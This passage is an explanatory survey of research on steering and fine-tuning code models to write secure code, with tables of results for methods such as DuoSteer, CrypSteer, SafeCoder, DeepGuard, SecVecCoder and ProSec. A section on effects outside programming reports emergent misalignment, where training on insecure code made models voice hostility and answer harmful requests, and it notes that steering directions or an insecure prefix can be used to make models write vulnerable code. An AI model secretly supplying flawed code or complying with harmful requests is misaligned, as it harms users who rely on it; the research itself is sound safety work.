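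**Mixture of Linear Corrections** uses a separate correction direction for each of nine weaknesses. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*. At each token, it runs a simple classifier for each weakness and adds the matching correction if the activations resemble those of vulnerable code. The corrections shrink as the program gets longer because their effects accumulate.

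One version of the method raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that CodeQL rated secure from 76.8% to 84.3%, and the share of HumanEval exercises the model solved from 79.9% to 82.0%. The paper's headline gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in functional correctness come from different versions. On the 3B and 14B models, even the best version improved security by only about one point. Yu and colleagues measured security and functional correctness on different tasks, so the results do not show whether the programs rated secure also worked.

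**DuoSteer** adds a second direction to protect functionality. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) built a security direction for each of five weaknesses from pairs of programs the model itself had written. The second direction is the difference between secure programs that work and secure programs that don't.

They applied both directions to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To choose which heads to steer, they switched heads off one at a time and measured how much each one's removal changed the model's preference for the secure version. The heads whose activations best distinguished secure from vulnerable code generally weren't the ones that most influenced what the model wrote. Steering the influential heads usually removed more vulnerabilities.

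The results for Llama 3.1 8B on 274 Python tasks from SecCodePLT were:

| Weakness | Vulnerable, before | Vulnerable, steered | Working, before | Working, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
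| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

The second direction mattered most for unsafe deserialisation. With the security direction alone, 19.6% of the programs were still vulnerable and only 54.9% worked. For code injection, the security direction alone lowered the share of working programs from 25.5% to 9.8%, and adding the second direction restored it. Results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were similar, with large reductions in cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialisation.

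These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Yan and Yao chose the settings that worked best for each weakness on the test tasks. When they chose the settings using other data, steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. CodeQL judged security, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs worked.

Yan and Yao also calculate an overall score by multiplying the share of outputs that work by the share that are secure. This score equals the combined rate, the share that are both working and secure, only if the two properties are independent. For unsafe deserialisation before steering, the score was 20.8%, but the combined rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 35.3%. Steering raised the combined rate to 94.1%, a gain of at least 58.8 percentage points.

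**CrypSteer** targets cryptographic interfaces, the library functions that programs use to encrypt data, generate keys or compute hashes. For *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues generated 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten kinds of misuse. The two programs in each pair differ in only one decision, such as whether to use the hash function SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1.

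CrypSteer records the difference in activations for each pair. Some kinds of repair produced differences more than 14 times as long as others and would have dominated a plain average, so CrypSteer scales every difference to the same length. It then searches for a single axis that fits the differences well and points towards secure code for as many kinds of misuse as possible.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting direction on five models, with 6,000 programs each. The share of programs with a secure cryptographic choice rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the share that were both secure and valid rose by 2 to 10 points. They counted a program as valid if it compiled or parsed and made the required calls correctly, since they did not run functional tests. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 47.5% to 57.2% secure and valid, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B least, from 50.6% to 52.9%.

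Subtracting the direction lowered the share of Llama's code that was secure from 62.1% to 33.2%, which is good evidence that the direction affects security. It also means that anyone who can add the direction to make a model's code more secure can subtract it to do the opposite.

### Choosing the strength

Stronger steering removes more vulnerabilities up to a point, but it also pushes the activations further from their usual range. The model may then repeat itself or make syntax errors. In a separate run, Wendlinger and colleagues varied the strength for Llama 3.1 8B:

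| Strength α | Working | Working and secure | Secure, among distinct programs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 49.3% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 67.4% |

A developer who measured only security would choose a strength of 3, even though it produces fewer programs that both work and are secure than no steering does. For four of the five models, doubling CrypSteer's standard strength also reduced the share of programs that were both secure and valid.

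Steering less often can preserve functionality. When Yu and colleagues applied their corrections to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at full strength throughout the program, the secure share was 85.8%, but the model solved only 69.6% of HumanEval exercises. Letting the corrections fade gave almost the same security (84.3%) and raised the HumanEval score to 82.0%. Both results were worse when the system applied the fading corrections at every token, whether or not the classifiers found a risk.

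The best strength also depends on the weakness. For DuoSteer's security direction on Llama, the best strength ranged from 2 to 5 standard deviations of the activations. A developer therefore needs labelled tasks to tune the strength for each weakness.

### Whether a direction works for other weaknesses

Lu and colleagues tested whether CrypSteer's direction also prevents weaknesses that were absent from the data used to build it. They rebuilt the direction without the kind of misuse they then tested it on, and it kept 73% to 95% of its security gain, depending on the model. The test was not completely independent, because they had chosen the layer and the unit of strength using all ten kinds of misuse.

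The shared direction produced more secure and valid programs than separate directions for each combination of misuse and language. This is surprising because the directions for different kinds of misuse were only weakly related, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For the same misuse in different languages, the average was between 0.6 and 0.7. Lu and colleagues suggest that combining many repairs cancels out details of individual programs.

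All ten kinds of misuse concern cryptography, however, so the experiment does not show that the same direction would prevent SQL injection. SCS-Code's direction comes from a broader mix of weaknesses. The examples were all in Python, but the direction also improved results on benchmarks that include other languages. But according to the analysers, Llama 3.1 steered with it wrote no secure programs for CodeGuard+'s tasks on code injection (CWE-94) or unsafe text in logs (CWE-117).

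Steering may work best when a weakness has one standard repair. In Yan and Yao's data, most repairs for unsafe deserialisation replaced one dangerous function with a safe one, and steering removed every flaw that CodeQL could detect. For path traversal, more than half of the pairs had no clear type of repair, and steering barely helped. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only five weaknesses.

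Directions are also specific to a model. Yu and colleagues took corrections from three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and applied them to Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size and structure. The share of secure code rose from 75.3% to 78.0% for the 3B model, hardly changed for the 7B model, and fell from 63.6% to 58.2% for the 14B model. Developers will probably need to build a new direction for each model.

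### Why an ordinary API is not enough

None of these methods works through an ordinary API, which gives only black-box access. Constrained beam search has to block and insert tokens while keeping track of many partial programs. Co-decoding does not need the large model's weights, but before the large model continues, it needs the probability of any token that the small model might propose. Steering has to change the model's internal activations, and Yan and Yao note that closed APIs do not expose them. *DeepGuard* (2026), which combines security signals from several layers, has the same limitation.

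Customers of a closed model can therefore use these methods only if the provider builds them in. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can apply them directly, but the four steering studies tested only models with 3 to 16 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether steering would help much larger models, which make fewer of the simple mistakes in these benchmarks.

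## Supervised fine-tuning on secure code

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights once, whereas decoding methods have to act every time the model writes a program. After SFT, the model can generate code in the ordinary way, and users don't have to ask for security or run a second model. SFT is limited mainly by the supply of good examples for the model to reproduce.

### Where the examples come from

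Public repositories contain many commits that repair vulnerabilities. As with the data for classifiers, these commits often change unrelated code too, and a model trained on them learns to imitate the irrelevant edits. For SVEN, a training method from 2023, He and Vechev therefore checked the repairs by hand. They kept 803 pairs of insecure and secure programs in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. The dataset is small, but *DeepGuard* and other methods from 2026 still train on it.

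He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, automated the search for a successor called SafeCoder. Very few commits survived their checks:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits | 145 million |
| Small commits whose message contains a keyword for a weakness | 150,000 |
| Commits in projects that CodeQL could analyse | 25,000 |
| Commits after which CodeQL no longer found the weakness | 1,211 |
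| Examples left after cleaning and reducing two over-represented CWEs | 465 |

A commit counted as small if it changed at most 40 lines in two files, since larger commits usually do more than repair a flaw. For each pair of vulnerable and fixed code, GPT-4 then wrote a request that described what both versions do without mentioning security. The 465 examples cover 23 CWEs in six languages. Adding SVEN's pairs brings the total to 1,268 examples and 25 CWEs. Some combinations of CWE and language had only a few examples, so He and colleagues duplicated those examples until each combination had at least 20 or 40.

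This procedure uses CodeQL to determine what counts as a repair, so the data contains no repairs of flaws that CodeQL cannot detect, such as the invoice function's failure to check who owns an invoice.

*HexaCoder* (Hajipour et al., 2024) uses a stronger language model to create training pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. A static analyser identifies the flaw in a vulnerable program for a chosen CWE, and the stronger model repairs it. Each example also includes the libraries that the secure version needs. The fine-tuned model writes the import statements before the rest of the program, so it is less likely to start from an unsafe library. The paper reported up to 85% fewer vulnerable programs than with earlier methods. Synthetic data lets developers choose which weaknesses to cover, but only among those that the analyser can find and the stronger model can repair.

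Developers can use rejection sampling to fine-tune a model on its own programs, keeping only those that pass the functional tests and the vulnerability classifier.

Insecure programs that the classifier wrongly accepts become training examples, and their share of the data depends on how developers choose among the accepted programs. The invented model from the section on rejection sampling always writes insecure code for a quarter of tasks, the hard ones, and does so 6.7% of the time for the rest. The classifier again catches 80% of insecure programs and wrongly rejects 12% of secure ones. If developers draw eight programs per task and keep all that the classifier accepts, 8.9% of the examples are insecure. If they keep one per task so that every task counts equally, 23% are insecure, because the classifier accepts at least one program for 83% of the hard tasks. In both cases, the data contains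 no secure solution to any hard task, so those solutions must come from a person or another model.

### Why the ordinary loss is inefficient

Standard SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the example answer *y* to a request *x*:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Every token counts equally in this sum, whether or not it has anything to do with security. The repair of `find_user` changes two lines:

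```diff
-    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
-    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
+    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
+    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Suppose the secure function has 35 tokens, 30 of which also appear in the insecure one. The model gives the question mark a probability of 20% and every other token 90%. The question mark then adds −log 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss, the other four changed tokens add 0.42 in total, and the 30 shared tokens add 3.16. Shared tokens therefore account for 61% of the loss. In a 300-token function with the same repair, they account for 94%.

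Training on the insecure function would reinforce the same shared tokens. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned one copy of each of six models on the secure halves of SVEN's pairs and another on the insecure halves, then compared the weight changes. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes ranged from 0.33 to 0.77, and between 86% and 96% of the weight changes had the same sign. Ordinary SFT on secure code thus mostly teaches a model to write code like the examples, and little of the change concerns security.

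### SVEN

SVEN leaves the model's weights fixed and trains two prefixes, one for secure code and one for insecure code. A prefix is a short series of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the user's request. Developers attach the secure prefix to get safer programs. The insecure prefix provides a contrast during training, and developers can also use it to test how easily someone could make the model write vulnerable code.

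The training loss has three terms. Let *mₜ* be 1 if token *t* differs between the two versions of a program and 0 otherwise. *P₊* is the model's probability with the prefix that matches the program, *P₋* its probability with the opposite prefix, and *P₀* its probability without a prefix.

1. The likelihood term, −Σ mₜ log P₊(yₜ), applies the ordinary loss to the changed tokens only.
2. The contrastive term, −Σ mₜ log [P₊(yₜ) / (P₊(yₜ) + P₋(yₜ))], rewards a difference between the prefixes. If both prefixes give the question mark 60%, its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the insecure prefix gives it only 20%, the loss falls to −log 0.75 = 0.29.
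3. The third term, Σ (1 − mₜ) D_KL(P₊ ‖ P₀), applies to the unchanged tokens. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. This term keeps the model close to its original behaviour wherever security is not at stake.

He and Vechev reported that the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, and that the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. They used CodeQL to check the programs' security and other tasks to measure whether the model could still write working code.

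### SafeCoder

SafeCoder trains the model's own weights, either all of them or small added matrices (LoRA). It mixes the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers: 33,000 programming examples for coding models and 18,000 conversations for general ones. The loss depends on the example:

- For an ordinary answer, SafeCoder uses the standard loss on all tokens.
- For a secure program, it uses −Σ mₜ log P(yₜ), which raises the probability of the changed tokens.
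- For an insecure program, it uses the unlikelihood loss −Σ mₜ log(1 − P(yₜ)), which lowers their probability.

If the model gives the insecure quotation mark a probability of 80%, the unlikelihood loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. At 10%, the loss is 0.11, so training most strongly discourages the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested six models with one to seven billion parameters on 60 tasks. According to CodeQL, 59% to 70% of the programs were secure after ordinary instruction tuning, and 89% to 93% were secure with SafeCoder. The share of HumanEval exercises solved fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points across the six models, so their claim that SafeCoder does not make models less useful is nearly right. CodeQL was also used to select the mined training data, which favours the method, and later tests that checked each program for both security and function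 found less consistent gains.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the share of secure programs:

| Version | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| With both security losses on all tokens | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| With SVEN's examples only | 74.1% | 69.2% |

Besides causing dilution, applying the losses to all tokens is harmful because training on the secure example raises the probability of shared tokens such as `SELECT`, while training on the insecure example lowers it. Leaving out the 465 mined examples caused the largest drop in performance, mostly because the model then did poorly on CWEs that SVEN's data does not cover.

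### DeepGuard

*DeepGuard* (2026) combines fine-tuning with a change to the token probabilities during generation. It starts from the observation that methods such as SafeCoder draw their training signal from the model's last layer, which is specialised in predicting the next token. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the classifier was most confident at a layer before the last.

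During fine-tuning, a small network combines the activations of the top four layers and gives each program a security score *s* between 0 and 1. The full loss is

L = L_likelihood + 0.5 × max(0, Δ − (s_secure − s_insecure)) + D_KL(P₀ ‖ P),

where *Δ* is the gap in score that training aims for, *P₀* belongs to the original model and *P* to the fine-tuned one. With *Δ* = 0.5 and scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the security term is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.5.

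Training also produces a fixed table with one number per token. During training, a token's number rises whenever the token occurs in a secure program and falls whenever it occurs in an insecure one. At every step of generation, the system adds these numbers to the scores from which the model computes token probabilities, and it gives them more weight if the request looks risky. In one example, this made the model less likely to start a formatted string with `f`, and the model passed a system command's arguments as a list instead.

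DeepGuard raised the combined rate for each of the five models on 18 tasks from CodeGuard+. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 69.6% to 80.8% and Seed-Coder-8B from 61.8% to 80.7%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained only 1.6 points. Constrained decoding did better than DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models, but it relied on hand-written constraints for each task.

For Seed-Coder, the fine-tuning itself appears to have contributed little. When Huang and colleagues turned off the adjustment during generation, the combined rate was 61.5%, slightly below the original model's. The adjustment also applies to harmless tasks. With it, Seed-Coder solved 72.1% of HumanEval exercises, compared with 79.6% without it and 77.4% before fine-tuning.

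The explanation based on layers is also incomplete. In the four models where the signal weakened towards the end of the network, it peaked between 26% and 71% of the way through, so the top four layers did not include the peak. Using four layers did help Seed-Coder, which reached only 73.8% with the last layer alone.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Wang and colleagues use the insecure copy of a model to remove what the two copies have in common. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

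τ_secure = W_secure − W_original and τ_insecure = W_insecure − W_original.

Their method, SecVecCoder, adds the first and subtracts a multiple of the second:

W_new = W_original + τ_secure − θ × τ_insecure.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Both kinds of training raise the first by 0.3, perhaps because the model learns the style of the examples. Secure training raises the second by 0.1, and insecure training lowers it by 0.1. With *θ* = 1, the total change is (0, 0.2), so the shared part cancels and the security part doubles. With *θ* = 1.5, the total change is (−0.15, 0.25). The security part is larger still, but the shared part is now reversed, which may damage the model's ability to write working code.

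Subtraction therefore works best when the two changes have little in common. Vectors from ordinary SFT improved the combined rate by an average of 10% relative to the original models, even at the best setting for each. Vectors trained with SafeCoder's loss functions improved it by 22%. The best vectors improved it by 36% and came from localised preference optimisation, which compares the two programs in a pair and concentrates on the tokens that differ. SecVecCoder uses these vectors with *θ* = 1.5.

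The table shows combined rates on CodeGuard+, with results for DeepGuard from the same tests. The first three columns of results cover 17 tasks on the nine CWEs in the training data, and the last three cover 12 tasks on four other CWEs.

| Model | Original | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder | Original, other CWEs | DeepGuard, other CWEs | SecVecCoder, other CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 73.3% | 70.3% | 91.7% |
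| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 73.4% | 96.0% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 69.6% | 73.4% | 57.5% | 39.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 68.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 67.8% | 70.6% | 46.7% | 29.3% | 48.7% |

Leaving out the subtracted vector lowered the combined rate on the first 17 tasks by 4 to 20 points, and leaving out the added vector lowered it by up to 18 points.

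These gains are large, but they were measured on only 17 tasks, so one task that changes from always failing to always succeeding adds 5.9 points to the overall rate. Sampling 100 programs per task does little to reduce this uncertainty, because a low sampling temperature makes the programs similar. Wang and colleagues also chose *θ* = 1.5 because it gave the best average on these same 17 tasks, so the results on them are probably somewhat optimistic.

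### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

All the models above have open weights and at most eight billion parameters. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the providers' services, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on their own machine. Each model had a separate version for Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, trained on only 54 hand-written secure examples.

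They compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. One showed the model an insecure program to avoid, another listed security instructions, and the third contained a security prompt that the model had written itself, a technique known as meta prompting. CodeQL and a script for Go checked ten programs per task. The researchers then added up the severity of all the weaknesses found, on a scale from 0 to 10 for each. These are averages for the four fine-tuned models:

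| Method | Reduction in total severity | Reduction in programs with a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure program to avoid | 22% | 12% |
| Security instructions | 43% | 35% |
| Meta prompting | 59% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 65% |

All the reductions are relative to the same models without any of these methods. The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 80% as an improvement over meta prompting. For GPT-4.1 in Python, meta prompting reduced severity by 88%, slightly more than the 83% from fine-tuning.

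Fine-tuning had a major advantage in this comparison because its training data contained secure solutions to the same ten test tasks, so the models could partly reproduce what they had seen. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues therefore tried three new tasks involving weaknesses that the training data covered. The benefit mostly remained but varied. For GPT-4.1 in Python, fine-tuning reduced severity by 83% on the new tasks, compared with 74% on the matching old ones. For DeepSeek in Java, the reduction was 61% on the new tasks, compared with 79% on the old ones. Three tasks are too few to establish how much of fine-tuning's lead over prompting would remain on unfamiliar code.

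The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the type of weakness. It eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation in all four models, but reduced poor input validation (CWE-20) by only 33% in o4-mini. As with steering, weaknesses with a standard fix were the easiest to prevent. Fine-tuning also introduced fewer new weaknesses than prompting did. It added a new type of weakness without fully removing any of the original ones in 5% of cases, compared with about 11% for meta prompting.

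Developers can combine fine-tuning with prompting. In a small experiment with three tasks, adding security instructions to a fine-tuned model reduced severity further in 76.5% of comparisons, and adding meta prompting did so in 47.1%. The study measured function separately from security and did not report a combined rate. GPT-6 Sol wrote the functional tests, and pass rates dropped noticeably in some settings, especially in Go.

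### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can weaken abilities the examples do not cover, which is called catastrophic forgetting. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 34.8% of HumanEval problems before DeepGuard's fine-tuning and 29.4% afterwards, even with DeepGuard's adjustment during generation turned off. Other models improved on the same test.

The term that keeps a model close to its original probabilities limits forgetting. When Huang and colleagues removed it from *DeepGuard*, the secure share of Seed-Coder's working programs rose from 93% to 98%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 86.6% to 74.1%. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 80.7% to 73.0%. If the term is too strong, the model cannot change enough to become more secure. He and colleagues tested SVEN's training method with eight weights for this term and found a steady trade-off between security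 and function. SafeCoder did better on both in their comparison, probably because its training also includes ordinary examples, which let the model practise other tasks.

Fine-tuning on ordinary programming examples can also cause forgetting. CodeLlama-7B scored 39.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before instruction tuning. It scored 27.1% after tuning on ordinary programming examples alone, and 28.6% with SafeCoder's security data added. Comparing SafeCoder only with the original model would have made the security data appear responsible for the drop.

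### Weaknesses outside the training data

A model that learns to use query parameters may still handle user input unsafely in other contexts. He et al. tested SafeCoder on CWEs absent from its training data. The share of secure programs rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral-7B, barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B. On the CWEs in the training data, SafeCoder raised the share by more than 20 percentage points for each of these models.

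The newer methods appear to transfer better, but part of this improvement depends on the measure. *DeepGuard* reports high security on four new CWEs, measured as a share of working programs. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same CWEs, every working program from StarCoder2-3B with DeepGuard was secure, but only 36.0% of its programs worked, down from 59.2% for the original model. DeepGuard lowered the combined rate on these CWEs for five of the six models, as the table above shows.

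SecVecCoder raised it for all six, by 2 to 39 points. This is the best evidence so far that a change in weights can carry over to other weaknesses. But one of the four CWEs, buffer overflow (CWE-119), is a broader category that includes two of the memory errors in the training data. Both sets of tasks also ask for a C program that returns the array element at a position the user chooses. A stricter test would leave whole families of weaknesses, such as all memory errors, out of the training data.

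### Effects outside programming

Fine-tuning on code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure answers that did not mention the flaw. When asked unrelated questions, the models sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility towards people. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

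The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone does not seem to be the cause. One explanation is that secretly giving a user dangerous code is something a careless or malicious person would do, and training on such examples makes the model more like that kind of person in general.

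This matters for secure-code training because a dataset with wrong labels may contain many insecure answers to innocent requests. It is also a reason to test a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning on code that is actually secure. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as a control in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and another on insecure code, using the same settings. They then gave each copy 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks and counted the coherent answers that complied.

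| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The original model complied with none of the requests. Training on secure code alone made it comply with 31 of 313 requests on the first benchmark and 45 of 300 on the second, about half as many as after training on insecure code.

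These numbers probably reflect a loss of refusals more than general hostility towards people. Earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and training on thousands of examples in which the model does what it is told could have that effect. Cao and colleagues had no third copy trained on ordinary programming answers, so they cannot tell whether secure code has any effect of its own. They also ran the secure-code control on only one model, and the effect of insecure code varied widely among the six models they tested. On StrongREJECT, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave slightly fewer harmful answers after training on insecure code.

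In the same experiment, Cao and colleagues tested a form of activation steering. They measured the average change in the model's activations after fine-tuning on secure code and added it to the original model's activations. The steered model gave no harmful answers on either benchmark, so this average change does not reproduce the loss of refusals that fine-tuning caused. When they used the change from insecure code instead, the steered model complied with 23.3% and 35.3% of the requests, more than the fine-tuned model itself.

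SafeCoder's mixture of ordinary conversations and security examples might reduce this side effect, especially if the conversations include refusals. He and colleagues did not test this, as their general tests covered only knowledge, truthfulness and programming. SecVecCoder trains a deliberately insecure copy of the model and subtracts the change. This might also remove some of the harmful behaviour that insecure code induces, but Wang and colleagues tested only programming.

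## Preference optimisation on secure and insecure pairs

Supervised fine-tuning on a secure program raises the probability of every token in it, including the many it shares with insecure code. Preference optimisation instead trains on pairs of programs for the same request, a preferred secure one and a rejected insecure one, and the loss depends on the difference between the model's scores for the two. The two versions of `find_user` are identical up to `name = `, so making that opening more probable raises both scores equally and doesn't reduce the loss. Training has to change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, starting with the question mark and the quotation mark.

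SafeCoder also learns from insecure programs, but it scores each program separately. A preference loss directly compares the secure and insecure programs in a pair, and its gradient shrinks once the model clearly favours the secure one.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log (P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)) − log (P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x))])

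Here *x* is the request, *y₊* the secure program and *y₋* the insecure one. *P* is the probability under the model being trained, and *P₀* is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how far the model can move from the reference before the gradient of the loss becomes small.

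Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made that program more probable. At the start both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the log-ratios have reached +0.4 for the secure program and −0.6 for the insecure one. The secure program is then about 1.5 times as probable as before, and the insecure one about half as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 1.0, and multiplying by *β* gives 0.1. Since σ(0.1) = 0.525, the loss is −log 0.525 = 0.644.

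The next update raises the log-probability of the secure program and lowers that of the insecure one, both with weight β × (1 − 0.525) = 0.0475. If the difference were 30 instead of 1, the weight would be a tenth as large.

SimPO, a later variant, makes three changes:

L = −log σ((β / |y₊|) × log P(y₊ | x) − (β / |y₋|) × log P(y₋ | x) − γ)

SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory. It divides each program's log-probability by the program's length in tokens, |y|, so that long programs are not penalised for their length. It also subtracts a margin *γ*, so the secure program must score higher than the insecure one by a set amount. With *β* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.5, an average log-probability per token of −0.20 for the secure program and −0.25 for the insecure one gives a loss of 0.93. The secure program leads by only 0.05 per token, and meeting the margin takes a lead of *γ*/*β* ≈ 0.33.

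When two nearly identical programs differ in length, dividing by length stops their shared opening from cancelling out of the SimPO loss. If the secure version has 40 tokens and the insecure one 35, each token of the opening has a weight of 1/40 in the first score and 1/35 in the second. SimPO can then lower its loss slightly by making those harmless tokens less probable.

### What makes a useful pair

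The two programs in a pair should differ in security and little else. Yan and Yao, who built pairs for activation steering, took both programs from the same prompt so that differences in wording between prompts could not influence the result. They got few pairs for code injection and unsafe deserialisation because the models seldom wrote vulnerable code for those prompts.

The two programs in a pair must also differ by the right amount. *RAPO-Sol* (2026) applies preference training to Solidity, a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains. It points out that a rejected program that differs only in style gives a weak signal, while a heavily corrupted one makes the comparison trivial. Its rejected programs therefore stay close to the original but differ in the parts that validate input, control access, handle data or call other contracts.

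Many developers take both programs from the model they are about to train. For their vulnerability detector, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from the model itself, to keep the training data close to what it would write. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) also sampled from the model being trained, but for ordinary programming. For one of their models, adding solutions from another source made the results worse.

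### ProSec

ProSec builds its pairs from the mistakes of the model it will train. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, describe these steps:

1. **Write risky tasks.** For each combination of language and CWE, a general model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) describes situations in which the weakness tends to arise. It then rewrites ordinary programming requests to create such a situation without mentioning the weakness.
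2. **Collect flaws.** The target model attempts each task several times, and a static analyser picks out the insecure programs.
3. **Repair and check.** The target model receives each insecure program with the analyser's report and writes several fixes. ProSec keeps those that the analyser passes, then removes near-duplicates and programs that have syntax errors or leave out unchanged code.
4. **Add ordinary pairs.** For the original, harmless request, the model's normal program becomes the preferred answer and the security fix becomes the rejected one.
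5. **Train.** The model trains with SimPO on a mixture of both kinds of pair.

In one example, the original request is for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text. The rewritten task is to build a web application that also displays the user's text. This creates a risk of cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's browser. The developers generated 10,000 tasks per CWE and kept 2,000 varied ones, for about $5. The rewritten tasks led to an average of 309 insecure programs for each combination of language and CWE, compared with 12 for the original requests.

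Pairing insecure first attempts with unflagged ones would be simpler, but an unflagged program may avoid the risky operation altogether, for example by listing the files in a fixed directory instead of the one the user chose. Asking the model to fix the insecure program makes this less likely, though ProSec does not run functional tests on the fixes. The paper's example of a secure fix passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a string, so the program would crash.

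The ordinary pairs prevent overuse of the fixes. A model trained only on security pairs might write code that cleans all text before printing it, even in a command-line program where this would corrupt the output. To find the most useful ordinary pairs, Xu, Su and colleagues first trained the model on security pairs alone for 1,000 steps, saving a copy every 100 steps. They then looked for normal programs whose probability fell across these copies as the probability of the related fix rose, and kept the two most affected programs for each security pair.

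The final dataset has about 10,000 pairs, roughly seven times as many as SafeCoder's. The table compares models preference-trained on each dataset, using 694 tasks from CyberSecEval and two general programming benchmarks in several languages.

| Model and training data | Vulnerable programs | Solved, HumanEval | Solved, MXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder data | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
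| Phi-3-mini, ProSec data | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, original | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder data | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec data | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

The paper describes ProSec's models as 25% to 35% more secure than SafeCoder's. These figures are relative reductions in vulnerable code, equal to 11 and 14 percentage points. The two datasets gave almost the same result in Python, so the advantage came mostly from other languages. On three other models, ProSec lowered the share of vulnerable code by 7 to 12 points.

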